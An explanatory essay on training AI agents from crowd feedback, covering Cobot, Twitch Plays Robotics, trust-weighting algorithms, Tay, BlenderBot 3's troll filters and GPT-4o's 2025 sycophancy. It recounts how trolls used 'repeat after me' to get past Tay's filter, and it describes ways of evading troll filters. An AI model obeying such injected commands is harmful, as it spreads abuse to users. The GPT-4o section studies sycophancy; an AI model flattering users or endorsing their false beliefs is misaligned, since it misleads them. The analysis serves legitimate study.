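Viewers of the AI Village told the agents what to do, but a crowd can also let an agent act and then judge the result. It is much easier to see whether a robot has jumped than to work out how it should move its joints, so people can use these judgments to train agents they couldn't steer by hand.

Agents usually learn from such judgements through reinforcement learning. At each step the agent observes its situation, called the state, and picks an action. It then receives a number, the reward, which is positive for approval and negative for disapproval. Over many steps it adjusts its policy, the rule that gives each action a probability in each state, to make actions that lead to higher rewards more likely. A program often calculates the rewards, but when a crowd gives them, people may disagree, get bored or leave.

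### Cobot in the Living Room

LambdaMOO, which Pavel Curtis founded at Xerox PARC in 1990, is a text-based virtual mansion where people move between rooms, chat, and type verbs such as "hug" to act on each other. *A Social Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, 2000) describes Cobot, a program that connected to LambdaMOO like any other user. Cobot spent most of its time in the Living Room, usually with five to twenty people. It was already popular for answering questions about who talked to whom, and in May 2000 the researchers let it start speaking without being asked.

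Every few minutes Cobot chose one of nine actions. Four raised sports or politics as a topic, and two started a "roll call", a local word game in which someone announces a phrase such as "TIRED OF LEWINSKY ROLL CALL" and everyone who agrees joins in. Cobot could also comment on the mood of the room, introduce two people it hadn't yet seen interact, or stay silent.

Anyone could type "reward" or "punish" at any time. Cobot also counted a hug as a weak reward and a spank as a weak punishment, since people already did both to it. It credited all feedback to its latest unprompted action. Someone who rewarded it for answering a question could therefore reinforce an unrelated roll call by accident.

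For each user, Cobot tracked how active they were, how often others addressed them, and how many of their usual companions were present. It also tracked the pace of the conversation, the recent use of verbs such as "grin", which room it was in, and whether anyone had just held a roll call.

### Separate preferences for each user

Isbell and colleagues had Cobot learn separately from each user's rewards, although adding up everyone's rewards would have been simplest. They did this because different people wanted different things and it mattered who was in the room. A single learner would have had to work out from very little data how much the presence of each of some 250 people mattered. They also expected a few users to give far more feedback than the rest, and didn't want those users to control Cobot's behaviour for everyone.

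One person, called User M in the paper, gave 594 of the 3,171 rewards and punishments, or 19%. User M loved roll calls, so if Cobot had pooled the rewards, everyone else would have had to put up with more of them, even when User M was away.

Cobot chose its actions from a mixture of the policies it had learned for the people present. Shelton, one of the Cobot researchers, explains the details in a companion paper, *Balancing Multiple Sources of Reward in Reinforcement Learning*. Shelton's method gives each person present an equal, limited vote on what the agent does, so no one gains influence by handing out bigger rewards.

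Suppose one user wants only roll calls and another wants an even mix of roll calls and silence. If the agent averages these wishes, it holds a roll call 75% of the time. The second user could get the even mix by pretending to want only silence. Shelton's algorithm does this kind of exaggerating for users. It uses the rewards to estimate what each person wants, then keeps adjusting each person's vote to whatever serves them best given the other votes, until nobody would gain from a change to their own vote alone (a Nash equilibrium). It stores what each user wants as well as their vote, so if the first user leaves, it recalculates and gives the second an even mix.

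Shelton concludes that nobody could do better by lying about their rewards, but the guarantee seems narrower. At a Nash equilibrium, nobody gains by changing their own vote while the others stay fixed, but false rewards could also change the votes the algorithm casts for other people.

The same paper shows why adding up rewards can fail. In a simulation, one user rewards an agent for travelling around a loop on the left, and another rewards it for travelling around a loop on the right. Both loops earn the same total, so an agent that maximises the sum can stay on one forever and ignore the other user's loop. Averaging the users' preferred moves also fails, because the agent dithers in the middle, as a robot does when close votes mix parts of two plans. Under Shelton's algorithm, both users put most of their vote at the junction between the loops. The agent picks a direction there at random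 and then completes the loop.

### Why the rewards dried up

Cobot took 63,123 unprompted actions in five months, and users rewarded or punished only about one in twenty of them. Of the 254 users who gave feedback, 218 did so 20 times or fewer and only 15 did so 50 times or more.

For most of these people, Cobot gave all nine actions about the same probability. For User M, it learned to choose roll calls 99% of the time. User S, who gave feedback only 69 times, liked comments about the room, and Cobot learned to choose those 38% of the time, compared with 11% if it had picked at random. Cobot's behaviour shifted towards either user's tastes when they entered and shifted back when they left. It also learned some finer distinctions, such as that User O objected to roll calls mainly when there had already been a lot of them.

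An agent's average reward normally rises as it learns, but Cobot's fell. Isbell and colleagues say this happened because people in LambdaMOO valued novelty and grew tired of things they had once enjoyed, and because satisfied users saw no need to keep saying so. Users M and S both gave less feedback over time, even though Cobot had learned what they wanted.

The democracy voters in Twitch Plays Pokémon also stopped voting once they had democracy mode, and they soon lost it. Cobot remembered each user's preferences, so User M didn't have to keep rewarding roll calls. But Cobot then couldn't distinguish a satisfied user from one who had lost interest.

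The researchers had much the same difficulty. They showed that Cobot's policies matched the rewards it had received, so the learning algorithm worked, but they did not show that people enjoyed the result. Users M and S may have gone quiet because they were bored. The researchers also had no version of Cobot trained by one person to compare with the crowd-trained one.

Some people didn't want Cobot to talk at all. Isbell, Kearns and colleagues (2006), in *Cobot in LambdaMOO*, report complaints that it had made the Living Room noisier. They added a "silence" verb that let any one user stop Cobot from speaking aloud to anyone for a random length of time. To guard against disruptive users, they also let a group of trusted regulars make Cobot ignore particular players, rather than relying on anything it had learned.

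### Judging whether a robot has jumped

Twitch Plays Robotics, from Josh Bongard's group at the University of Vermont, borrowed the format of Twitch Plays Pokémon. *Robots can ground crowd-proposed symbols by forming theories of group mind* (Anetsberger and Bongard, 2016) describes the first run, which began in October 2015 and lasted 22 days. Viewers typed any command they liked into the chat, and every three minutes the most popular one took effect. The stream then showed six simulated robots for 30 seconds each, and viewers typed "y" or "n" to say whether each was obeying.

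The robots moved their joints at random, regardless of the command, and viewers used the command only to know what to judge. The researchers wanted to collect judgements first and then test whether a robot could learn to predict them.

The video ran 10 to 20 seconds late, so viewers' judgements often arrived after the robot had been replaced. The researchers gave successive robots different colours and asked viewers to name the colour, so "by" meant that the blue robot was obeying. A similar delay had made the *Pokémon* character very hard to steer. Delay does much less harm to feedback, because a late judgement is as useful as a prompt one if the system can match it to the right robot.

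The run drew 424 people, who entered 8,943 command votes and 7,503 judgements. They could ask for anything, but the most popular commands suited the robots' bodies. "Jump" won 385 times and "walk forward" 58 times.

Anetsberger and Bongard tested whether the judgements contained a pattern by taking 1,712 robots that viewers had judged under the command "jump" and running them again with touch sensors. They trained small neural networks on half of these robots to predict the balance of yes and no votes from the sensor readings, then tested the networks on the other half. They did this 100 times for each of two body types. About 78% of the robots had received only "no" votes, so a network could have scored well by always predicting "no". To prevent this, they gave the robots with at least one "yes" vote the same total weight as the rest.

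They also ran two controls. In one, they shuffled the judgements among the test robots, which should make no difference if viewers had voted at random. In the other, they used networks with random connections. The trained networks predicted the real judgements significantly better than either control. Robots that spent less time touching the ground also got more approval, although the researchers couldn't tell whether the networks had learned this or something subtler.

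This is good evidence that viewers meant something consistent by "jump", but weaker evidence about a "group mind". Robots that were judged at all averaged only 1.2 judgements each, so the networks were mostly predicting one viewer's judgement rather than how a group would divide.

Nearly nine in ten of the 57,108 robot runs received no recorded judgement. The researchers ended the experiment when hardly anyone was still taking part.

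### Ten bodies and an argument about running

For the next run, in the summer of 2017, the researchers tried harder to keep people interested. They introduced a new robot every hour, awarded points for taking part and displayed the top five users (Mahoor, Felag and Bongard, 2017, *Morphology dictates a robot's ability to ground crowd-proposed language*). In 31 days, 550 people gave 12,247 yes-or-no judgements and 4,982 likes and dislikes.

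The robots had ten body types, ranging from a sphere with a pendulum inside to a tree with 30 segments. This time the robots received the command, as a number fed into the neural network that moved them, and they could evolve. The system repeatedly picked two robots. If one was more obedient and better liked than the other, and had been shown no more times, a mutated copy of it replaced the other.

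The researchers then trained a "critic" for each of the eight body types with enough data. Each critic was a network that predicted how viewers would judge the robot under "move" or "stop". Seven critics did better than a control with shuffled judgements, but the one for a four-legged robot didn't do significantly better. The critics for a starfish-shaped robot and a table-shaped one had the lowest errors, though not significantly lower than those for every other type. Mahoor and colleagues suggest that viewers may have found it easier to tell what these two robots were doing, but they didn't test this.

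The robots didn't evolve to obey more commands. The researchers mainly blame "catastrophic forgetting", in which learning something new erases what came before. Robots that had adapted to one command tended to die out when the crowd chose another. The system also represented each command as a random number between −1 and 1, which probably made this worse, because "run" and "stop" could have had almost the same number.

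Viewers also disagreed about what the words meant. When a blue robot moved under the command "run", one viewer voted no because it was only walking, and another voted yes and explained, "thats how i run". Neither viewer was trolling, but a yes and a no cancel out to a score of zero.

### Estimating reliability without knowing the answers

When raters share a goal but differ in skill, an algorithm can do better than counting them all equally, even without knowing which answers were right. Legion did this crudely by giving more weight to people who agreed with the crowd. More careful methods use how often each pair of raters agrees.

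Suppose three people watch many pairs of video clips and say which clip in each pair shows the better behaviour. Ann is right 90% of the time, Ben 80% and Cat 60%, and their errors are independent. The algorithm receives only their answers, in which Ann and Ben agree 74% of the time, Ann and Cat 58%, and Ben and Cat 56%.

Let *c* be twice the rate of agreement minus one, which gives 0.48, 0.16 and 0.12 for the three pairs. Let *w* be twice a rater's accuracy minus one. If errors are independent, the *c* of any pair equals the product of the two raters' *w*, so the algorithm can solve for Ann:

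*w*(Ann)² = *c*(Ann, Ben) × *c*(Ann, Cat) ÷ *c*(Ben, Cat) = 0.48 × 0.16 ÷ 0.12 = 0.64

Ann's *w* is therefore 0.8, which means an accuracy of 90%. The same steps recover the right figures for Ben and Cat.

In *Crowd-PrefRL*, Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern (2024) apply this idea to larger crowds with a method that calculates every rater's weight at once from the whole table of agreements. They simulated crowds of 7, 11 and 15 raters, most with error rates between 15% and 40%. The weighted vote was more accurate than a majority vote in about 90% of the crowds, usually by less than four percentage points, and the gain was largest where raters' skill varied most.

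In nearly all the crowds, the weighted vote was also more accurate than the best single rater. This is one of the few direct comparisons between a crowd and its best member, but it covers only the accuracy of the answers, not the behaviour of agents trained on them. Chhan and colleagues also trained simulated robots on weighted and majority answers. When the crowd's skill varied widely, the robots trained on weighted answers moved better in all three tasks than those trained on majority answers.

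Their method requires every rater to answer every question, which is unrealistic for volunteers like Cobot's, who ignored 19 out of 20 actions.

### When the majority is wrong

The equation for Ann has a second solution, *w* = −0.8, which also squares to 0.64 and would mean that Ann is right only 10% of the time. If Ben were then right 20% of the time and Cat 40%, all three would agree with each other as often as before. Collecting more answers can't rule this out, so the algorithm has to assume that most raters are more often right than wrong.

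Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, test what happens when that assumption fails. Their method learns a trust value α for each rater while it learns the reward *R* for each clip:

P(rater prefers clip 1) = σ(α × (*R*₁ − *R*₂))

The function σ turns any number into a probability. If clip 1 deserves one point more than clip 2, a rater with a trust of 1 prefers it 73% of the time, a rater with a trust of 0 half the time, and a rater with a trust of −1 27% of the time. A troll who reliably picks the worse clip gets a negative trust, so the algorithm reverses the troll's answers, much as the negative weights do in *Crowdsourcing Controller*. The raters don't all have to judge the same clips.

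The researchers ran the algorithm 200 times with each of several mixtures of simulated raters. The table shows how often it learned the right rewards rather than their opposite. In the "blank start" it began with equal rewards for all clips, and in the "random start" it began with large random rewards.

| Raters | Right with a blank start | Right with a random start |
|---|---|---|
| 3 reliable, 1 answering at random | 100% | 18% |
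| 3 reliable, 1 troll | 100% | 36% |
| 1 reliable, 3 trolls | 0% | 62.5% |

When the algorithm starts blank, it first treats all raters alike, so the larger group sets the direction. It then rates people who agree with that direction as more reliable, which reinforces the direction. When it starts from random guesses, those guesses determine which raters look reliable, and it can end up treating the troll as reliable.

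Hosseini and colleagues also tried all 66 possible mixtures of ten raters. With a blank start, the algorithm was right about 99% of the time when reliable raters outnumbered trolls, close to chance when the numbers were equal, and wrong when trolls outnumbered reliable raters. Raters who answered at random made little difference unless those numbers were close, so a crowd can train an agent well even if most of its members are guessing, as long as reliable raters clearly outnumber trolls.

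When the trolls do win, the few good raters are worse off than under a simple majority vote. They would lose that vote too, but the algorithm also gives them negative trust, so it counts their answers against the behaviour they want.

A majority can also mislead the algorithm unintentionally. Suppose Ben and Cat are each right 60% of the time but always give the same answer, perhaps because one copies the other. Ann is still right 90% of the time and now agrees with each of them 58% of the time. The equation estimates Ann's accuracy at 58%, and Ben's and Cat's at 100%. Twitch Plays Robotics was open to this kind of error because it displayed votes as they came in, and Mahoor and colleagues saw viewers copying one another.

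These methods can also misclassify a minority as trolls. Chhan and colleagues simulated 11 raters who wanted a hopping robot to run forward and four who wanted it to jump high. The weights separated the two groups, which would help a designer who wanted to serve both, as Cobot did. But an algorithm that reversed the four raters' answers could teach the robot to stay low. After more training, the robot could run and jump at once, and the two groups no longer disagreed.

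### Asking less and checking against the world

If people give less feedback over time, an agent should ask for it only when it matters. *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2025) describes an agent that asks several trainers only about the actions it is least sure of, and estimates each trainer's reliability as the answers arrive.

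They build on an earlier algorithm in which each approval multiplies the odds in favour of an action by *C* ÷ (1 − *C*), where *C* is the trainer's chance of being right. Approval from a trainer who is right 80% of the time multiplies the odds by 4. At 60% the multiplier is 1.5, at 50% approval changes nothing, and at 20% it cuts the odds to a quarter.

Agents that asked about actions they were unsure about learned faster in most tasks, which included simple games, and controlled blood sugar better than the alternatives in simulated patients with type 1 diabetes. The trainers were also simulated, so the experiments couldn't test whether real people would keep answering longer if asked less often.

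The agents also received rewards from the task itself, which gave them some protection against a bad majority. If most trainers approve of a dose that sends a patient's blood sugar to a dangerous level, the simulator's reward counts against their approval. Cobot had no such check, because only the people in the Living Room could say whether they wanted another roll call.

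## Chatbots that learned from the public: Tay and BlenderBot 3

Cobot's rewards came from users of one virtual mansion, and the later reward experiments used simulated trolls. Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on March 23, 2016, was open to anyone on Twitter and the messaging apps Kik and GroupMe. Real trolls reached it within hours, and Microsoft took it offline after about 16 hours because of what it was posting. In 2022 Meta released BlenderBot 3, another chatbot meant to improve by talking to the public. Its developers planned to collect the conversations first, filter out the trolls and train only on the rest.

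### Sixteen hours on Twitter

Tay imitated a 19-year-old American girl, and Microsoft aimed it at people aged 18 to 24. According to the BBC's *Microsoft chatbot is taught to swear on Twitter*, Microsoft built it with large amounts of anonymised public data and help from a group that included improvisational comedians. The company told users that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets".

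At 11 that morning, users of the message board 4chan started a thread about the new bot. The blog Exploring Possibility Space (2016) used tweets and posts to reconstruct what happened next. For almost six hours the trolls tried whatever came to mind, and got some laughs but no lasting change in Tay. At about 4:50 p.m. a Twitter user discovered that Tay would post any text that came after the words "repeat after me". Instructions for using this feature were on 4chan five minutes later.

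By the time Tay signed off just after midnight, it had posted more than 96,000 tweets, or about 100 a minute, far too many for staff to read before they went out. Microsoft spent the next morning deleting the worst of them. It first said that some of Tay's responses were inappropriate "as it learns". In another statement, carried by Spokane Public Radio (2016), it blamed "a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's commenting skills". On March 25 Microsoft apologised in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), where it blamed a coordinated attack on a vulnerability it had overlooked.

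Microsoft accidentally put Tay back online a week later during testing. Fortune (2016) reported that it got stuck in a loop, replying to itself and several other accounts. Without any provocation from trolls, it posted "You are too fast, please take a rest" several times a second to more than 200,000 followers, until Microsoft made the account private.

### What Tay repeated and what it learned

A program can repeat a sentence without learning anything from it, so Tay's repeating hate speech on request does not by itself show that Tay learned it. The popular story is nonetheless that the public taught Tay to be a Nazi. BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi* described "repeat after me" as a game that trolls used to make Tay learn hate speech, which it then produced by itself.

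The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft’s AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016) searched Tay's tweets and found that many of the nastiest were text that users had asked it to repeat. Exploring Possibility Space at first claimed that the repeated text also entered Tay's language system and came out again in other conversations, but withdrew the claim after a search for examples found none. The mistake was easy to make because trolls shared screenshots of Tay's replies, and a repeated sentence looks like Tay's own when the screenshot leaves out the request.

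Some offensive tweets did come unprompted. When a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay answered that he had "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". Exploring Possibility Space considered this a typical garbled sentence from a program that had been trained on a lot of text, had linked Hitler, totalitarianism and atheism, and had then attached them to the wrong person. Tay could easily have formed those links before launch, so the tweet doesn't show that trolls had taught it anything.

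Tay's opinions were also inconsistent. Within 15 hours it called feminism a "cult" and a "cancer" but also posted "i love feminism now". If a hostile crowd had steadily retrained it, its tweets should have drifted in one direction. The Verge's examples look more like the output of a program drawing on many people's sentences, possibly including some from people talking to it that day.

To settle whether Tay learned from trolls, someone would need to find phrases that trolls introduced after the launch and check whether Tay later used them unprompted with other people. Microsoft never released the logs needed to do this. It also didn't say what Tay kept from its conversations, how quickly that affected its replies, or how many of the offensive tweets were copies.

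Microsoft also never explained where "repeat after me" came from. flyingpenguin's *Repeat After Me* argues that Tay used rules from ALICE, an older open-source chatbot, and that Microsoft forgot to remove the one for this phrase. That would explain why Tay obeyed the phrase so literally, but it is an outsider's inference from Tay's behaviour.

Tay seems to have had some filters, despite reports that it had none. Sources at Microsoft told BuzzFeed News that it did, and in one exchange Tay declined to comment on an anti-Semitic remark. The same user then typed "repeat after me" and got Tay to post the remark. The filter evidently didn't stop text that Tay was copying.

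Tay therefore posted most of its worst tweets by carrying out users' commands, as a robot or game character would, and the trolls didn't have to outvote anybody. In Twitch Plays Pokémon, a troll's "down" had to compete with everyone else's "left" and "right". But Tay answered each person separately, so a single troll could make it post any sentence even if all the other users were polite.

A crowd, or even one person, can corrupt a bot that does learn from its conversations. Exploring Possibility Space quotes a developer whose chatbot turned racist a day or two after it went live. The logs showed that the cause was one particularly vitriolic user. The developer left the bot running, and months later it was much less racist but still relapsed occasionally.

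### Collecting first and training later

BlenderBot 3 had its own website, open to adults in the United States. Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *BlenderBot 3*, call their approach continual learning, but they planned to train in large batches, and the model stayed the same while people talked to it. The bot could save notes on what a user said, such as that they had a black cat, and bring them up later in its conversation with that user. A troll could fill the notes with nonsense, but this wouldn't retrain the model that everyone else was using.

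Users could give each message a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. After a thumbs-down they chose a reason, such as "off topic" or "rude", and the bot apologised and sometimes asked what it should have done better. Anyone who didn't want their conversation used for research could untick a box.

A safety classifier and a keyword list checked both the user's messages and the bot's replies. If either flagged a message, the bot changed the subject. These checks were meant to prevent offensive replies during the conversation, and keeping trolls out of later training was a separate task.

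Feedback of this kind had improved BlenderBot 2 in an earlier experiment with paid workers. The chatbot initially gave good responses 33.2% of the time. Training on simple good-or-bad ratings raised this to 37.8%, and adding feedback on which part of the system had failed, such as its web search, raised it to 47.0%. The public was less dependable than paid workers, though. In a sample of messages from BlenderBot 3's users, raters judged 31% to be poor quality and 42% of those to be rude or inappropriate, or about 13% of all messages.

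### Six kinds of troll

Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) developed the filters for BlenderBot 3 in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*. To measure how well the filters worked, the researchers needed data that identified the trolls, so they built a test called SafetyMix from real messages and simulated users.

Each user supplies about ten messages and labels each one safe or unsafe. A small language model learns to tell safe from unsafe using 200 of these labelled messages, and the researchers test it on 1,000 correctly labelled messages. Only 100 of the test messages are unsafe, so the researchers average the model's accuracy on the two types, which gives a model that calls everything safe a score of 50% instead of 90%.

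Honest users, whom Ju and colleagues call helpers, always label correctly. Half the users are trolls, with only one kind of troll present at a time. The standard troll gives the wrong label 80% of the time. The "master troll" does the same but chooses messages that are hard to judge, such as insults without rude words. The "gaslight troll" submits only hard-to-spot offensive messages and marks them all safe.

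The simplest filter checks one message at a time. It splits the data into parts, trains a model on all but one, and uses that model to predict the labels in the part left out. If a prediction differs from the user's label, the filter removes that message. It repeats this for every part, then trains the final model on the remaining messages.

Another filter first counts how often each user's labels disagree with the predictions and discards everything from users whose labels disagree too often. It then removes individual messages from the remaining users as before. The table gives the final model's error rate with each filter and with a perfect filter that removes exactly the mislabelled messages.

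| Trolls in the data | What they do | No filter | Filter by message | Filter by user and message | Perfect filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 4% | 5% | 5% | 4% |
| Standard | Give the wrong label 80% of the time | 31% | 19% | 12% | 8% |
| Master | Do the same with hard messages | 29% | 18% | 11% | 5% |
| Lazy | Label at random 80% of the time | 16% | 8% | 8% | 6% |
| Safe | Mark everything safe | 21% | 20% | 10% | 6% |
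| Unsafe | Mark everything unsafe | 22% | 21% | 10% | 5% |
| Gaslight | Mark subtly offensive messages safe | 21% | 31% | 28% | 5% |

When trolls marked everything safe or everything unsafe, the message filter barely helped, but checking users as well as messages roughly halved the error. Checking both made no difference against lazy trolls. Discarding suspicious users without checking anyone else's messages had an error rate of 23% against standard trolls, which was worse than the message filter. Ju and colleagues consider discarding users too severe, because even a troll labels some messages correctly.

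Apart from the perfect filter, no filter did better against gaslight trolls than having no filter, and most did worse. Ju and colleagues suggest that this is partly because the data contained no correctly labelled examples of such subtle messages. That can't be the whole explanation, since the perfect filter had no such examples to learn from either and still got the error rate down to 5%. Oddly, discarding whole users raised the error rate from 21% to 38%, even though in this case it removed only trolls' data and caught 63% of it.

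### Why a user's record helps

If a filter's predictions are wrong 20% of the time, filtering one message at a time removes a fifth of the helpers' correct labels. But over ten messages, its predictions differ from a helper's labels only twice on average, and from a standard troll's almost seven times. Removing everyone with at least five mismatches excludes about 94% of the trolls and only 3% of the helpers. The errors in single predictions mostly cancel out, as in the jury theorem.

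Ju and colleagues also tested a softer method that combines both kinds of evidence:

score = α × trust in this message + (1 − α) × average trust in the user's other messages

Trust is the probability that the model assigns to the user's label, and α sets how much the single message counts. For example, if α is 0.5 and a label has a trust of 0.45, the score is 0.68 for a user whose other labels average 0.9, and 0.38 for a user whose other labels average 0.3. A filter that removes everything below 0.5 keeps the first user's label and drops the second's, although both labels have the same trust. This method reduced the error with standard trolls to 15%. Of the methods that used people's records, it was the only one that added no error when there were no trolls.

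All of these filters depend on the model being right more often than wrong, and the model learns from helpers and trolls alike. When half the users mislabel 80% of their messages, 60% of the labels are still correct. When only 50% were correct, the unfiltered model did no better than chance. If most labels were wrong, the model would probably learn the wrong labels and throw out the helpers, much as Hosseini and colleagues' algorithm did when trolls outnumbered reliable raters.

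Ju and colleagues then tried the softer method on 527 real messages from BlenderBot 3's users, replacing the label check with an existing safety classifier. Using each person's other messages improved detection here too. But the "troll-like" labels came from raters' answers to the question "Is the last message a good response?", and a confused or bored user can give a bad response without trolling. The researchers also measured only how well the method found those messages, and did not retrain BlenderBot 3 on the filtered data to see whether it improved.

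### Trolls who behave well or start again

Some trolls behave well most of the time. If a troll mislabels only 20% of messages, the filter in the example above disagrees with about 30% of their labels, and only about 19% of such trolls reach five disagreements. They also do less damage, because each gives two false labels instead of eight, and checking single messages will catch some of those. A patient troll could avoid both checks by labelling obvious messages correctly and saving the false labels for messages the model can't judge. The main results in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* cover trolls who mislabel 80% of the time, so they provide little evidence about patient ones.

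A simpler way around the filter is to open new accounts. If someone opens ten accounts and sends one message from each, none of the accounts has a record, so the filter can only judge each message on its own. Ju and colleagues didn't test this, but it is plausible, since Sims reportedly stuffed the ballot in the Kasparov game the same way.

Developers could ignore users until they have a record, but they would lose many honest people who, like many players of Twitch Plays Pokémon, take part only once or twice. A chatbot that requires a login can make new accounts harder to create, which probably helps more than a better formula.

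### What the delay is good for

If a bot learns immediately, a troll can see within minutes what works and tell others, but if training happens weeks or months later, the troll has to guess. The delay also gives users time to build up the records that the filters need, and lets developers compare a new version with the old one before releasing it. Shuster and colleagues planned to publish such comparisons.

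If nobody filters the data, however, delaying training only means that the same abuse enters the model later, and it may stay there until the next round of training. Delay also can't prevent a bot from obeying a bad command or repeating something it learned before launch, and these two behaviors may account for most of what Tay posted. Blocking "repeat after me" would have stopped many of Tay's worst tweets even if Tay had kept learning from everyone.

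The two bots are a poor test of immediate against delayed learning, because nobody outside Microsoft knows how immediate Tay's learning was. The bots were also released six years apart, with different filters and audiences. Tay posted in public, where trolls could show off, while people talked to BlenderBot 3 one at a time on its own site. Even similar bots can fare very differently. BuzzFeed News noted that Microsoft had released bots like Tay in China and Japan without similar trouble.

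### Honest users who look like trolls

These filters treat disagreement as evidence of bad faith, as Legion's weights did. That is risky when judging whether a message is offensive, because people honestly disagree about it. Members of a group may use a word among themselves that outsiders consider a slur, or take offence at a joke that most people find harmless.

Suppose someone sincerely disagrees with the majority on 40% of the messages. Under the same filter as before, they have about a 47% chance of reaching five disagreements in ten and losing everything they contributed, compared with 3% for someone who shares the majority's views. Checking each message separately would remove many of their unusual labels but keep most of the rest. Using people's records makes the filter better at catching trolls, but also harsher on people who consistently hold a minority view.

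Ju and colleagues don't discuss honest minorities. They come closest when they report that some filters mistook helpers for trolls, which raised the error when there were no trolls from 4% to 5% or 6%. This understates the problem, because helpers in SafetyMix always give the correct label and so never sincerely disagree. Against standard trolls, the combined filter found 83% of the bad examples, but only 54% of the examples it removed were bad.

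They also mention, but didn't try, having trusted users deal with trolls, as Wikipedia's editors deal with vandals. Unlike these filters, a person can ask why somebody labelled a message as they did. But human judges can share the majority's blind spots, and reading every disputed message would be slow.

An easier check would be to mix in a few messages that nobody could honestly disagree about. Ju and colleagues vetted their paid raters similarly, by including a conversation to which they already knew the answer. Someone who calls a death threat safe is probably trolling or not paying attention, whereas someone who differs only on borderline jokes probably isn't. The check would miss trolls who take care to rate the obvious messages correctly, but it wouldn't exclude people who honestly hold minority views.

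Filtering out trolls also doesn't help when sincere users reward the wrong thing, as happened in April 2025 after OpenAI used thumbs ratings from ChatGPT to train an update to GPT-4o.

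## Thumbs-up ratings from users: GPT-4o in April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out a new version of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and users soon complained that it was fawning over them. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI wrote that the update also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about a day.

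As far as anyone knows, most people who rated ChatGPT's replies were honestly reporting whether they liked them, unlike the people who prompted Tay's worst tweets, who wanted it to misbehave.

### How a new reward weakened an old one

When OpenAI trains a model, it scores replies with several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI had reason to expect this to help, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But it believes the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter users and agree with them when it shouldn't.

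Adding a reward signal can weaken the others even if they stay the same. Suppose somebody shows ChatGPT a bad business plan. The main signal scores an honest reply 3 points above a flattering one, while the thumbs signal scores the flattering reply 4 points above the honest one. If the thumbs signal makes up 20% of the total reward, the honest reply scores 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 4 = 1.6 points higher overall, but if it makes up 50%, the flattering reply scores half a point higher. OpenAI hasn't published the weights, so outsiders can't tell how much influence the ratings had.

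OpenAI put less of the blame on the ratings in its second account than in its first. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". In the second, from May 2, it also considered the update's other changes, which included newer training data and changes to ChatGPT's memory of its users. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that together they may have contributed to the flattery. The company thought that user ratings had "likely" amplified the problem. Memory had made flattery worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect.

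Later research makes memory seem a more likely cause. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, tested 14 models with and without a profile of the user placed just before the user's message. With the profile, the models wrongly agreed with the user about 7 percentage points more often. To find out how much the ratings mattered in April 2025, OpenAI would have to train the same update without them and compare the results. Neither of its accounts reports such a test, so we can't say how much the ratings contributed, though they are a likely cause.

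### What a thumbs-up leaves out

A thumbs-up means that a user liked a reply, not that the reply was true. People who ask a question because they don't know the answer often can't tell whether the reply is correct, and users usually rate advice before anyone has tried it.

Users also can't see how the model treats other people. If ChatGPT tells someone that their business plan is brilliant, the praise may be deserved, but it is worthless if ChatGPT tells everyone the same thing. Adding up a million ratings doesn't help, because no one was rating how the model treats users overall.

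More ratings can make matters worse. If people choose a flattering reply over an honest one 52% of the time, the jury theorem implies that adding voters makes the flattering reply more likely to win. Among 10,000 people, it wins a majority more than 99.99% of the time.

Training can then turn a slight preference into a strong habit. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse how this happens when a model learns from a reward model trained on human comparisons. If all agreeing replies earn one reward and all correcting replies earn another, their result reduces to a simple formula:

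new odds of agreeing = old odds of agreeing × e^(β × reward gap)

The odds are the chance that the model agrees with a user's false belief divided by the chance that it doesn't. The reward gap is the extra reward for agreeing, and β measures how hard training pushes the model towards high rewards. If raters prefer agreement 52% of the time, the reward gap is about 0.08. A model that initially agrees with a false belief 20% of the time would then do so 36% of the time after training with a β of 10, and 73% of the time with a β of 30.

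The same formula implies that training hardly changes a model that almost never agrees with the false belief to begin with. It also implies that training makes the model more truthful when raters prefer corrections.

Shapira and colleagues tested whether publicly available reward models score replies higher when they agree with a user's mistake. They used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with the reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of the questions. When the researchers had a model write several replies and kept the highest-scoring one, the kept replies agreed with users more often on those questions and less often on the rest.

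Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that the bias is strongest when people rate replies to their own messages, because someone who holds a mistaken belief will tend to like a reply that agrees with it. They didn't test this conjecture, but it would apply to ChatGPT's thumbs ratings, which users give to replies to their own messages.

### How much people like flattery depends on whom you ask

The evidence that people generally prefer flattery is weaker than the GPT-4o episode suggests. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three collections of human judgements that developers use to train or rank models. An AI grader scored how much each reply validated the user. The table shows how often people preferred the more validating reply, minus how often they preferred the less validating one, in percentage points.

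| Collection | Who chose between the replies | All claims by users | Invalid moral claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors to a public website | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | −2.3 |

In many comparisons, the two replies were equally validating. People also often preferred validation when the user was right, which isn't flattery. The last column is more worrying because it shows that Chatbot Arena visitors strongly favoured replies that accepted users' unsound moral claims. The Community Alignment annotators slightly favoured replies that didn't.

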